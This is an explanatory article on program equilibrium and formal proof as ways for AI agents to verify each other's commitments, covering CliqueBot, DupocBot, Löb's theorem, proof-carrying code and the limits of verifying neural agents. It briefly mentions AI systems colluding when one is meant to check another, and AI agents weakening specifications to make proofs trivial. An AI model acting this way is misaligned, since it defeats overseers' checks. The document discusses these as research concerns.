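# Can AI agents verify each other's commitments at realistic scale?

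## What it means for one AI agent to verify another's commitment

An AI agent is a software system, now built around a large language model, that acts on behalf of a person or an organisation, for example by buying supplies, moving money or negotiating a contract. When two agents deal with each other, each may want a commitment from the other, meaning a rule for future action that the other has bound itself to follow and that others can rely on. People have long used contracts for this, and courts and reputations help enforce them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper in game theory, describes the legal contract as a conditional commitment, in which each side agrees to honour the terms if the other does. Programs can also read each other before either of them acts, and since the 1980s game theorists and logicians have studied what programs could achieve in this way. It is much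 less clear what the most capable AI systems could achieve, because their behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from code that somebody wrote.

### Two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose, just once, whether to cooperate or defect. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives a software version in which two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open their disks than if neither does, but each does best by keeping their own disk closed while the other's is open. The payoffs might be as follows, with agent A's first in each pair.

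| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that neither agent can see inside the other. If B is going to cooperate, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B is going to defect, A gets 0 by defecting and loses 1 by cooperating. A does better by one unit if it defects in either case, and the same is true for B, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 2. Talking beforehand does not help, since a defector loses nothing by promising to cooperate. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, adds the condition that the table must contain everything that matters to the players, including any damage that defection does to a reputation. The problem is milder in the many real dealings between agents that will involve such damage. The one-shot game isolates the case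 where only the commitment itself could support cooperation.

In Tennenholtz's program games, players choose programs instead of actions, and each program reads the others before acting. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can open and compare. Let U₁(p, q) be the first player's payoff when the two players submit programs p and q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching programs alone, so that U₁(p, q) ≥ U₁(p′, q) for every program p′, and likewise for the second player.

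The simplest cooperative example needs two lines:

```
if the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its exact copies. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the design back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

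When two CliqueBots meet, their texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player instead submits DefectBot, a program that always defects, the texts differ, CliqueBot also defects, and both players get 0. No other substitute does better, because CliqueBot defects against every text but its own, leaving the deviating player with 0 for defecting or −1 for cooperating. Two CliqueBots therefore form a program equilibrium in which both cooperate, even though the game has only one round. No opponent can exploit CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which is sure to cooperate back.

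Tennenholtz also proved more generally that a program equilibrium exists for every attainable set of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. In the table above that minimum is 0, which mutual defection also meets. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that ignore what they read and always defect are still in equilibrium. Reading code makes cooperation possible, but the players may still settle on defection.

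CliqueBot has a more practical weakness. Critch notes that two copies will defect against each other if someone adds a single comment to one of them, even though its behavior is unchanged. So will a copy written in C++ and a copy written in Python. Agents written by different people will hardly ever have identical text, and even two customers of one company will give their agents different instructions. A list of approved programs would let an agent cooperate with somewhat more programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone must decide in advance, outside the program, which ones belong on the list. They also consider letting each program simulate the other, but in the simple version each simulation starts another and neither program ever reaches a decision. They wanted an agent that could work out for itself whether a stranger's code would cooperate. The standard example is now DupocBot,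 which defects unless it finds a proof, within a fixed length, that its opponent cooperates with it.

### Proving that a program keeps to a rule

Proving things about programs is a field of its own. Formal verification means proving, by machine-checked mathematics, that a program meets a stated property on all the inputs covered. *seL4*, an account of the verification of an operating-system kernel, illustrates the need for it with a fragment of code that comes to three lines in plain words:

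```
read two whole numbers, x and y
if x < y, set z to x / y
otherwise, set z to y / x
```

A tester might try x = 4 with y = 2, and then x = 8 with y = 16. These two runs execute every line without an error, but the program fails on x = 0 and y = −1. Zero is not less than −1, so the last line runs and divides −1 by zero. The second line fails in the same way when x = −1 and y = 0. A careful tester would find both cases here, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having tried every input that matters.

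Verification begins with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Suppose a program divides by y if x < y and by x otherwise, and its specification is "for all whole numbers x and y, the program never divides by zero". This is false for some inputs, such as x = y = 0, so any attempt to prove it will get stuck on them. The programmer can repair the code or narrow the claim, for example to "for all whole numbers x and y greater than zero". The proof then covers infinitely many inputs with two cases. If x < y, the program divides by y, and otherwise it divides by x, both of which are greater than zero.

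People write longer arguments of this kind in a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean that holds the proof in a formal language and checks it mechanically. A small component, the kernel, compares each step with the rules of the logic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rest of the software can be large and faulty without harm, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof wherever it came from. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) makes the same point about AI, noting that the checker will reject any nonsense a language model produces. Agent A can therefore accept a proof about B's code from B itself without trusting B, even when their interests are opposed.

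A still has to trust the specification, the mathematical model of the machine, the checker and the hardware. Together these form the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to have its intended meaning. The small example shows two ways the trusted base can fail. Its specification concerns only division by zero, so a program that set z to 7 every time would pass. The proof also treated x and y as numbers of any size, whereas a real computer stores each number in limited space. In a starker example from Avigad and colleagues, a theorem that "mul x y" always equals "mul y x" establishes nothing about multiplication if "mul" is defined wrongly.

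Checkers also fail, though rarely. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying a bogus proof of the theorem, only a few lines long, as checked. The bug was in a string-slicing function outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have since patched it, but anyone who relied on the display alone would have accepted the proof. The sensible precaution is to run several independently written checkers on the same proof.

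### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A checker works down the list, so the work grows roughly with the list's length. Finding a proof is harder because there is no list to start from. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) build a search procedure from a checking procedure. The search goes through all strings in alphabetical order and runs the checker on each one, until one passes or the search reaches a length limit. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With fifty symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of a hundred characters, and a hundred characters is a very short proof. Real searchers use heuristics and do much better, but finding a proof still takes most of the effort. In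 *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public service that writes Lean proofs with language models, generating the proofs takes 86% of the running time and checking them takes 9%.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers open since 1859, shows how much longer it can take to find a large proof than to check it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. Finding it took months of expert-guided work with the company's model Claude, according to press coverage summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A day after the release, Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled on university servers and that a second, independently written kernel had found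 no errors. Other mathematicians then cut the proof to about 113,000 lines. In *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking*, Molnár (2026) ran a full set of checks on this version with several different checkers, which took 3 hours and 47 minutes on eight processor cores of one workstation.

So the agent that makes a commitment, or the company behind it, could do the hard work of finding a proof once, and every counterparty could check it with little computation. The checking time depends on the length of the proof, and four hours, though quick for a famous theorem, is a long time for two agents about to close a deal.

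### What an AI agent consists of

The three-line program is all code. A frontier agent, one built on the most capable models of its day, is mostly something else.

An AI agent contains a modest amount of ordinary code. This code assembles a text, passes it to the model, reads the reply, carries out any action specified in the reply (such as a web search or a payment), adds the result to the text and repeats the process. The model itself consists of weights, which are numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Training sets these numbers, and no programmer chooses any of them individually. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The network turns the text into a reply through a very long series of arithmetic operations on them. The input text also keeps changing. It includes the owner's instructions, the agent's notes from earlier work, messages from other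 parties and the output of the agent's tools, and the set of tools may change from one week to the next.

How hard a commitment is to verify depends largely on which of these parts contains it. An example is the rule "never release payment before delivery". If ordinary code enforces it by blocking early payment whatever the model replies, the methods of the previous pages apply directly, at least to the extent that the code can tell whether delivery has happened. If the rule is a sentence in the instructions, whether the agent obeys it depends on the weights, and anyone who can edit the instructions can delete it. If the rule is a habit the model acquired in training, a verifier has no line of text to check.

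In theory, program equilibrium covers all of these cases. Duclaux and colleagues count model weights as possible "programs", along with software, company bylaws and national constitutions. In practice, code and weights differ greatly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, contrast code, which others can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify, with "opaque neural weights". In their experiments, each language model therefore writes a short Python program, and these programs read each other and play in place of the models. This makes the commitment legible, but it binds only the Python program. The model receives the result and may submit quite different code for the next round.

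### What a verifier has to establish

Before relying on another agent's commitment, an agent has to establish that the stated property matches the intended commitment, that the program has this property, that this program is the one running, and that it will remain the one running.

Stating the property correctly is hard. *ProofStudio* (2026), a paper on a browser-based tool for proof assistants, separates verification, which shows that a statement follows from its assumptions, from validation, which checks whether the statement captures what people wanted. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to prove a theorem about xv6, a small Unix-like operating system. The theorem says that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can output nothing but "hello world", barring errors and crashes. They note that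 the theorem does not require any output, so a system that stayed silent forever would satisfy it. They ran xv6 to confirm that it does print. Similarly, a seller's agent that had proved "I will ship nothing except what you ordered" could keep that commitment without shipping anything.

When the parties have opposed interests, a mistake in the specification may be deliberate. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs. One way an agent can cheat is by weakening a specification until it is trivial. Humans review every specification to prevent this, but the paper says they may still approve a wrong one.

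A proof can show that the program has the property, assuming the trusted base is sound. Program games concentrate on this part of verification, which is a familiar task for code of moderate size. It is harder for neural network weights, because the program is then a vast arithmetical expression with no structure that anyone designed.

Tennenholtz's model assumes the next requirement is met, because both programs run on a shared computer that executes the same text CliqueBot reads. Two companies' agents will normally run on separate machines, and a company could publish one program and run another. Even honest parties face a version of this problem. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), which proves properties of software for controlling AI systems, warns that the guarantees do not carry over if the running system departs from the model in the proofs. Its evidence that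 the two match comes from testing, which is weaker than proof. The running system matched a formal description of its logic in all of the more than 70,000 randomly generated test sequences.

The last requirement hardly arises in a one-shot game, where the programs act as soon as they read each other. A real commitment may have to hold for months. In that time the developer may replace the weights, the owner may rewrite the instructions, and the agent's memory will fill up with new material. A proof about the agent at the time of checking applies to the later agent only if the theorem allowed for every change in between, or if something prevents the changes.

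A mathematical proof is easier to verify than an agent's commitment. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also works through four criteria: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. All four fall under the first two requirements on an agent's list. Mathematicians can stop there because a theorem does not run on somebody else's computer and nobody can update it after the check. They also started with a formal statement that experts had already vetted, which two companies drafting a new agreement will seldom have.

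There are roughly three positions on whether AI agents can meet these requirements. The first is that capable agents will prove cooperation to each other, much as DupocBot does, because they will be good at finding proofs and will have a great deal to gain from them. The second is that proof will not be possible for such systems, because their behavior depends mostly on trained weights and on surroundings that no theorem describes. The third is that agents can do without a full proof, and that partial information about one another, or a language model's judgement of what the other agent's code does, may be enough to support cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses such a judgement in place of formal deduction.

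## The case that capable agents will prove cooperation to each other

Agents have an incentive to prove their cooperation to each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two agents that do so get 2 each instead of 0, and a similar gain is available in any deal where courts and reputations offer little protection. Critch suggests that systems able to reason about themselves and others may have economic value in collaboration and negotiation, and notes that access to each other's source code, an extreme scenario for two people, is trivial for computer systems. Critch and colleagues prove their theorems for reasoners that can derive beliefs from other beliefs, treat those derivations as objects and track the resources they use. They regard these abilities as features of general intelligence, since a reasoner without them would become more powerful by gaining them. If so, the theorems should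 fit AI agents better as the agents improve.

Some people who worry about advanced AI see a danger in the same premise. Much of humanity's power over other animals comes from coordinating through language and shared knowledge. Superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any person, might coordinate even better if they could read each other's source code. A group of them with different goals could then act together and exclude people, whose minds can't be read this way. Duclaux and colleagues have a similar but more immediate worry that AI systems could collude when one is supposed to check or challenge the other, as some safety plans require.

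Both the hope and the worry assume that such proofs exist and that agents can find them. A theorem establishes that they exist, although most people guess wrong when they hear the question.

### An agent that cooperates only on proof

DupocBot's name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Earlier papers call the same design FairBot.

```
DupocBot(k), after reading the opponent's source code:
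    go through every possible proof of at most k characters
    if one proves "the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)", cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

The number k is the proof budget, the length of the longest proof the agent will search for. The proofs are written in a fixed formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Those axioms are only about numbers, but any program's text can be encoded as a number, so the system can express facts about programs in any programming language.

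No opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only when it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. If the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate. DupocBot therefore never gets the −1 for cooperating with a defector, however small the budget. If the budget is too small, it merely defects against some agents with which it could have cooperated.

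CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the opposite design. It never exploits anyone, since it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect, but others can exploit it. Critch and colleagues work through its play against DefectBot. With a proof budget of 10 characters, CupodBot can't fit even the simplest proof, so it cooperates and loses. With a budget of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

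DupocBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, once its budget is large enough for the short proof, and it defects against DefectBot. Two DupocBots with large enough budgets also cooperate with each other. This is harder to work out because each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, which looks like a regress that would use up any budget and leave both defecting. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, and after around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% expected defection. Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof of mutual cooperation, for agents without a limit on their search, to Vladimir Slepnev.

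### How Löb's theorem ends the regress

The proof uses a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "the formal system has a proof of P". Löb's theorem applies to any system that includes Peano Arithmetic:

> If the system proves "□P → P", then the system proves P.

The system can seldom prove this condition, even though it seems obvious that whatever has a proof is true. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then "□P → P" means that the system never proves a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem a system that proved this would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is one of Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

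The condition does hold when a proof of P would make P true. Critch and colleagues retell a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Cooperation between two DupocBots works similarly, but it depends on proof rather than belief.

Let A and B be two DupocBots, perhaps written by different people. We ignore the budget for now. Let P be "A cooperates with B" and let Q be "B cooperates with A". Barasz and colleagues' argument then takes five lines.

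```
1.  □P → Q                     (B's code: B cooperates if it finds a proof of P)
2.  □Q → P                     (A's code: A cooperates if it finds a proof of Q)
3.  □(P and Q) → □P and □Q     (a proof of both gives a proof of each)
4.  □(P and Q) → (P and Q)     (from lines 1, 2 and 3)
5.  P and Q                    (from line 4, by Löb's theorem)
```

The formal system can carry out every step of the argument, so it contains a proof that both agents cooperate. Each agent's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates.

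This establishes the outcome but doesn't fully explain how the regress ends, because the last line relies entirely on Löb's theorem. The proof of the theorem shows where the regress stops. Let C be the statement "both agents cooperate".

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then C". Logicians have a general method for building sentences that refer to themselves, much as programmers can write a program that prints its own text.
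2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove the statement "Ψ has a proof". Combining this statement with Ψ gives a proof of C. Hence, if Ψ has a proof, C has one too.
3. The agents cooperate if C has a proof. Hence, if Ψ has a proof, C is true. But this is exactly what Ψ means, so the system has now proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, C follows.

Neither agent has to follow the other's reasoning about its own reasoning, and so on, because the single sentence Ψ replaces the whole infinite series. Only the third step uses a fact about the agents, namely that they act on a proof of cooperation once they have it.

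That fact also explains why the agents do not settle on mutual defection, which at first seems equally consistent. DupocBot acts on proofs of cooperation, whereas CupodBot acts on proofs of defection, so by the same theorem two CupodBots with large budgets both defect. CupodBot seems more generous but does worse against its own copy. Critch and colleagues extend the point to human institutions, advising any institution about to reveal its inner workings to consider first switching from CupodBot's rule to DupocBot's.

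### Fitting the proof into a budget

Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but every real agent must eventually stop searching for one. Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. The notation □ₙP means "P has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a proof length that grows faster than the logarithm of k.

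> If the system proves "for every k, □ₙp(k) → p(k), where n = f(k)", then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

For DupocBot, p(k) is "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)" and f(k) is k. The condition follows from the code, since DupocBot(k) cooperates if it finds a proof of p(k) of at most k characters. Both agents therefore cooperate when k is above the threshold.

The logarithm comes in because one general argument covers all large budgets. To apply that argument to a particular budget k, the proof must include k, and in binary even a budget of 10¹² takes only 40 digits. Multiplying the budget by a thousand adds about ten digits. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the space available for it, and it fits once the budget is large enough.

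Critch and colleagues list four conditions that the formal system must also meet. It must be able to express every computable function, write the number k in roughly log k characters, and allow abbreviations in the middle of a proof. Finally, for any proof of k characters, the system must contain a second proof that the first is valid, and the second proof can be at most some fixed multiple of k in length. The second step in the argument about Ψ requires a proof of this length. Critch's original theorem allows longer checking proofs if f grows correspondingly faster.

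Unlike CliqueBot, these agents can cooperate even when their code differs. Critch shows that two such agents with different budgets will cooperate if both budgets are large enough and each agent cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does. Each must also allow itself longer proofs for longer opponents, because a proof about a program has to refer to that program. According to Barasz and colleagues, the agents can be written in different programming languages and rely on different formal systems, even ones that contradict each other, as long as the systems share enough for the argument to work. The agents can also behave somewhat randomly. Critch and colleagues describe a DupocBot that cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two of these meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which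 is 98% when q is 99%.

Two DupocBots above the threshold form a program equilibrium. If one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's DupocBot will defect too, and the player who switched will get 0 instead of 2. No program that cooperates can get more than 2.

A game theorist might still object that DupocBot gives up a point by cooperating. If two DupocBots run on separate computers and print their decisions at the same moment, neither output can affect the other, so each would seem to gain by printing "defect". Critch replies that the benefit of cooperating comes earlier, when the opponent reads the code. A program that would switch to defection at the last moment is a different program, and DupocBot would have found no proof that it cooperates, so no program can defect against DupocBot and receive cooperation. The reply is convincing as long as the program that prints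 the decision is the one the opponent read.

### Letting the other agent supply the proof

The agents in these theorems use the alphabetical search described earlier, which is far too slow in practice, but the argument doesn't depend on the search order. Critch and colleagues note that if each agent happens to try the right proof first, both will finish in a tiny fraction of a second. They conjecture that two DupocBots with a sensible search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and they leave building such a pair as an open problem.

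One way to put the right proof first is to have the other side send it. Computer scientists developed this idea in the 1990s to run strangers' programs safely. In proof-carrying code, as Necula and Lee describe it, an operating-system kernel publishes a safety policy. Anyone who wants the kernel to run a program sends the machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof and, if it is valid, runs the program without monitoring it. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the host needs no cryptography or outside authority and does not have to trust the program's author.

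The computer scientist Adam Chlipala applies the technique to AI agents in the essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*. Chlipala imagines agents selling each other new skills as code, even when they are competitors with good reason to distrust one another. The receiving agent could in principle analyse the code from scratch, but its author understands it better and should supply the proof. A digital signature protects the receiver much less, because it shows only where the code came from, and the author may be hostile or have made an honest mistake. In one real case, which a valid signature would not have prevented, a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that appeared only in particular circumstances involving bitcoin.

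Chlipala also addresses the gap between the code people write and the code machines run. A compiler translates one into the other, and a faulty compiler can introduce errors into a program that its author had proved correct. A certifying compiler translates the proof along with the program, so the receiver can check the compiled code directly and doesn't have to trust the compiler.

This division of labour makes it much more plausible that agents will prove their commitments to each other. A seller's agent could send its code with a proof that it will deliver once it is paid. Only the agent that wants to be trusted has to be good at proving, and it has a good reason to write code that is easy to prove things about. DupocBot strengthens that incentive because it refuses to cooperate with programs that are too complex for it to analyse, even if they would cooperate.

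The history of proof-carrying code gives some reason for caution, though. Necula and Lee call generating the proofs the main practical difficulty. According to Chlipala, most of the original work aimed at memory safety, which roughly means that a program uses only the memory it was given. That is a far simpler property than keeping an agreement. Chlipala adds that choosing the right specification is still hard.

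Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call for powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements. They argue that people can demand a safety proof for each action a system recommends, even if the system itself is inscrutable. They expect this to become increasingly routine as AI gets better at proving theorems and researchers learn more about how neural networks work internally. These proofs are meant for people, but an agent that could prove to its owner that an action was safe could give the same proof to a counterparty.

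The proposal is attractive because a proof about a recommended action doesn't have to cover the network that recommended it. For example, if an agent recommends a piece of code, a checker can examine the code and ignore where it came from. DupocBot, however, needs a proof of what its opponent will do. If a neural network makes that decision, the proof has to cover the network, unless ordinary code around the network determines the outcome. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument therefore supports proofs between agents mainly where the commitment is in code.

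Barasz and colleagues ask whether their result implies that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and they answer, "In a word, no, not yet." They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code notably artificial, and they think the computations may be intractably long. They describe the theorems as "only a demonstration that it is possible".

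### What a machine-checked version took

The clearest evidence about the work involved comes from Duclaux and colleagues, who rebuilt the theory in the proof assistant Lean. Critch and colleagues had listed the properties a formal system would need without choosing a system. Duclaux and colleagues chose Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, for "cooperate" and "defect", and proved their results about programs that search for proofs in that system.

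One of these results settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot in Duclaux and colleagues' system. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot would defect and CupodBot would cooperate, but left the proof as an open problem. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in one program gives the other, which suggests an argument from symmetry, but the symmetry fails if the formal system treats the two words differently. Duclaux and colleagues designed their system to avoid this. Its only axiom about the two actions is that one is the number 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the actions throughout any proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

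The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because no opponent can exploit DupocBot. So both searches fail at every budget, and by default DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot loses 1.

The project also found a mistake about an even simpler-looking case. Critch and colleagues had described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In an exercise marked "easy", they said it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program. If DIMCID defects, the statement is trivially true because DIMCID does not cooperate. A proof that it will defect therefore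 leads it to defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that it does defect. That specialists were wrong about a program of about six lines is a good argument for having machines check such claims.

The formalization covers the behaviour of about a dozen programs, most of them only a few lines long. It has about 159,000 lines of Lean, with about 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months to develop. The authors designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean. To trust the results, a reader has to study only ten central definitions, because Lean's kernel checks everything that follows from them.

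The total number of lines overstates the work each new pair of agents would require. About 96,000 of the lines prove a single fact about the formal system, that it can verify its own proofs with a limited amount of work, and this won't need to be proved again for this system. The table of outcomes for twelve programs took about 20,000 lines, or roughly 250 for each of the 78 pairs. Proofs are also getting easier to write as AI systems improve. Supporters of the hopeful view can fairly describe most of the effort as groundwork that can be reused.

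The results are less encouraging about whether such agents could run. Duclaux and colleagues worked out each outcome by reasoning about the programs, because running the searches is computationally impractical. They also show that two DupocBots cooperate above some budget, but not what that budget is. Critch and colleagues had assumed that when one proof shows that another is valid, its length grows in proportion to the length of the other. Duclaux and colleagues could prove only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. That is enough for the theorem, since any power of log k eventually falls below k, but the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays above k until k reaches about 10³². A guarantee based on this bound alone would apply only to budgets too large for any computer, though the true threshold may be far lower.

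Duclaux and colleagues tested whether agents that could choose their programs would settle on one like DupocBot. They simulated populations of eight programs that met at random and could read each other fully, and programs with higher payoffs became more common. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but all 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When they added two programs, one of which singles out DupocBot for defection, the share of populations ending in full cooperation fell to 97.5%. They also ran versions in which programs had only partial information about their opponents. The simulations support the hopeful view for agents that already have such programs to choose from, but they don't account for the computation a real agent would need for the proof search.

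### When a failed search has to be proved

Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairs. The same obstacle kept them from settling the other nine. It can be seen in CupodTrollBot, a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot.

```
CupodTrollBot(k), after reading the opponent's source code:
    go through every possible proof of length k or less
    if one proves "the opponent's text is exactly CupodBot(k)", defect
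    otherwise, cooperate
```

Suppose CupodTrollBot meets DupocBot with the same budget. DupocBot's text is not CupodBot's, so the statement CupodTrollBot tries to prove is false, and a sound system cannot prove it. The search therefore fails whatever the budget, and CupodTrollBot cooperates. Anyone who reads the two programs can see this within a minute.

DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof of length k or less that CupodTrollBot cooperates. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its own search for a proof fails. DupocBot therefore needs a proof of length k or less that no proof of length k or less establishes a certain false statement. A proof that listed every candidate and rejected each one would be vastly longer than k.

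A human reader takes a shortcut by assuming that the system never proves anything false. DupocBot cannot do this, because the system cannot prove its own consistency. For any given n, the system can prove that no proof of length n or less ends in a contradiction, because this is a finite check. The logicians Friedman and Pudlák showed that the length of such a proof must be at least n raised to some small positive power. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, nobody has established whether a proof of length about n exists. They call this the bounded consistency problem. They also prove that if DupocBot's search succeeds here, then the system has a proof of length about k that it contains no contradiction of length about k. Showing that DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot would therefore also settle the bounded consistency problem. If no short enough proof exists, DupocBot defects against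 a program that cooperates with it.

No method will remove the difficulty entirely, because some failed searches provably have no short certificate. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of length k or less that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate, and the proof would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, the search fails, and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects" is true only because the search failed, and it has no proof of length k or less.

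An agent can avoid the problem by having a much larger budget than its opponent. A proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates exists, and a DupocBot with a large enough budget would find it. But two agents cannot each have a larger budget than the other, so the problem is most serious between agents with equal budgets.

The problem also affects PrudentBot, an agent that many people would prefer to DupocBot, so it matters beyond odd programs like CupodTrollBot that nobody has much reason to build. DupocBot cooperates even with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, and so gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault because much of the world behaves like an unconditional cooperator. With suitable payoffs, even a cold virus counts as one, because it could mutate to make its host sicker but does not, and nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading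 it. They designed PrudentBot to correct this fault by cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

An opponent that searches for proofs defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, so PrudentBot has to prove that this search fails. When proofs can be any length, Barasz and colleagues solve the problem by letting PrudentBot use a stronger formal system for this part, with an added axiom that the original system is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for an agent with a limited budget, for which the only remedy is a larger budget. They built a PrudentBot with a limited budget and worked out how it plays. Nobody yet knows whether the proofs of failure fit within that budget, which determines whether it cooperates with DupocBot or even with an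 exact copy of itself.

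## The case that proof will not reach frontier systems

The open questions about PrudentBot concern programs of a few lines. The answers would matter little to sceptics about proof, who doubt that anyone can prove much of interest about a frontier agent. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues against Tegmark, Omohundro and others who hope for mathematical guarantees about AI. The paper is about safety rather than bargaining, but an agent that wants to verify another's commitment faces the same difficulties.

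### Proofs about symbols and facts about the world

Dickson mainly argues that a proof covers a system of symbols, while the guarantees people want are about the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They established that the software would not fail through its own bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it. Self-driving cars also ship without any proof that they will not crash, despite the money and lives at stake. Dickson reasons that such proofs would be so valuable that we should already see some if they were practical.

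One obstacle is that nobody has good enough models. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, someone would have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions, and those may be harder to get than the model.

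According to a comment published with the essay, the proposals under attack were often narrower than this. They included proving that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials, and that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens. Commitments between agents can be narrow too. "I will never offer more than €500" is a rule about the messages an agent sends, which are already symbols. A promise that goods will arrive undamaged is about lorries and warehouses, so Dickson's argument applies in full. Many commercial promises lie in between. For example, an agent could prove that it will pay once the carrier's system records a delivery, but both sides would still have to trust the record.

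Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems but doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling and specification, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. AI's mathematical successes of 2026 were in theorem proving, where Dickson expected progress, so they do not weaken most of the argument.

### Writing down "keeps its agreement"

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, distinguishes four things: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. There is a gap between each and the next, and a proof about a program closes only the gap between specification and implementation. Trustworthy Systems, the team behind seL4, warns in *The Proof* that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

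Suppose a consultant's agent commits to deliver a competent market report by Friday. The deadline is easy to formalise, but it is harder to formalise "competent" or the common sense that people rely on when a contract doesn't cover what has happened. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods for agents built on language models, lists translation from ordinary language into the formal language of provers among the open problems. Making proofs easier to produce would not solve it. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA that develops mathematical assurance for AI. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that when proof search scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

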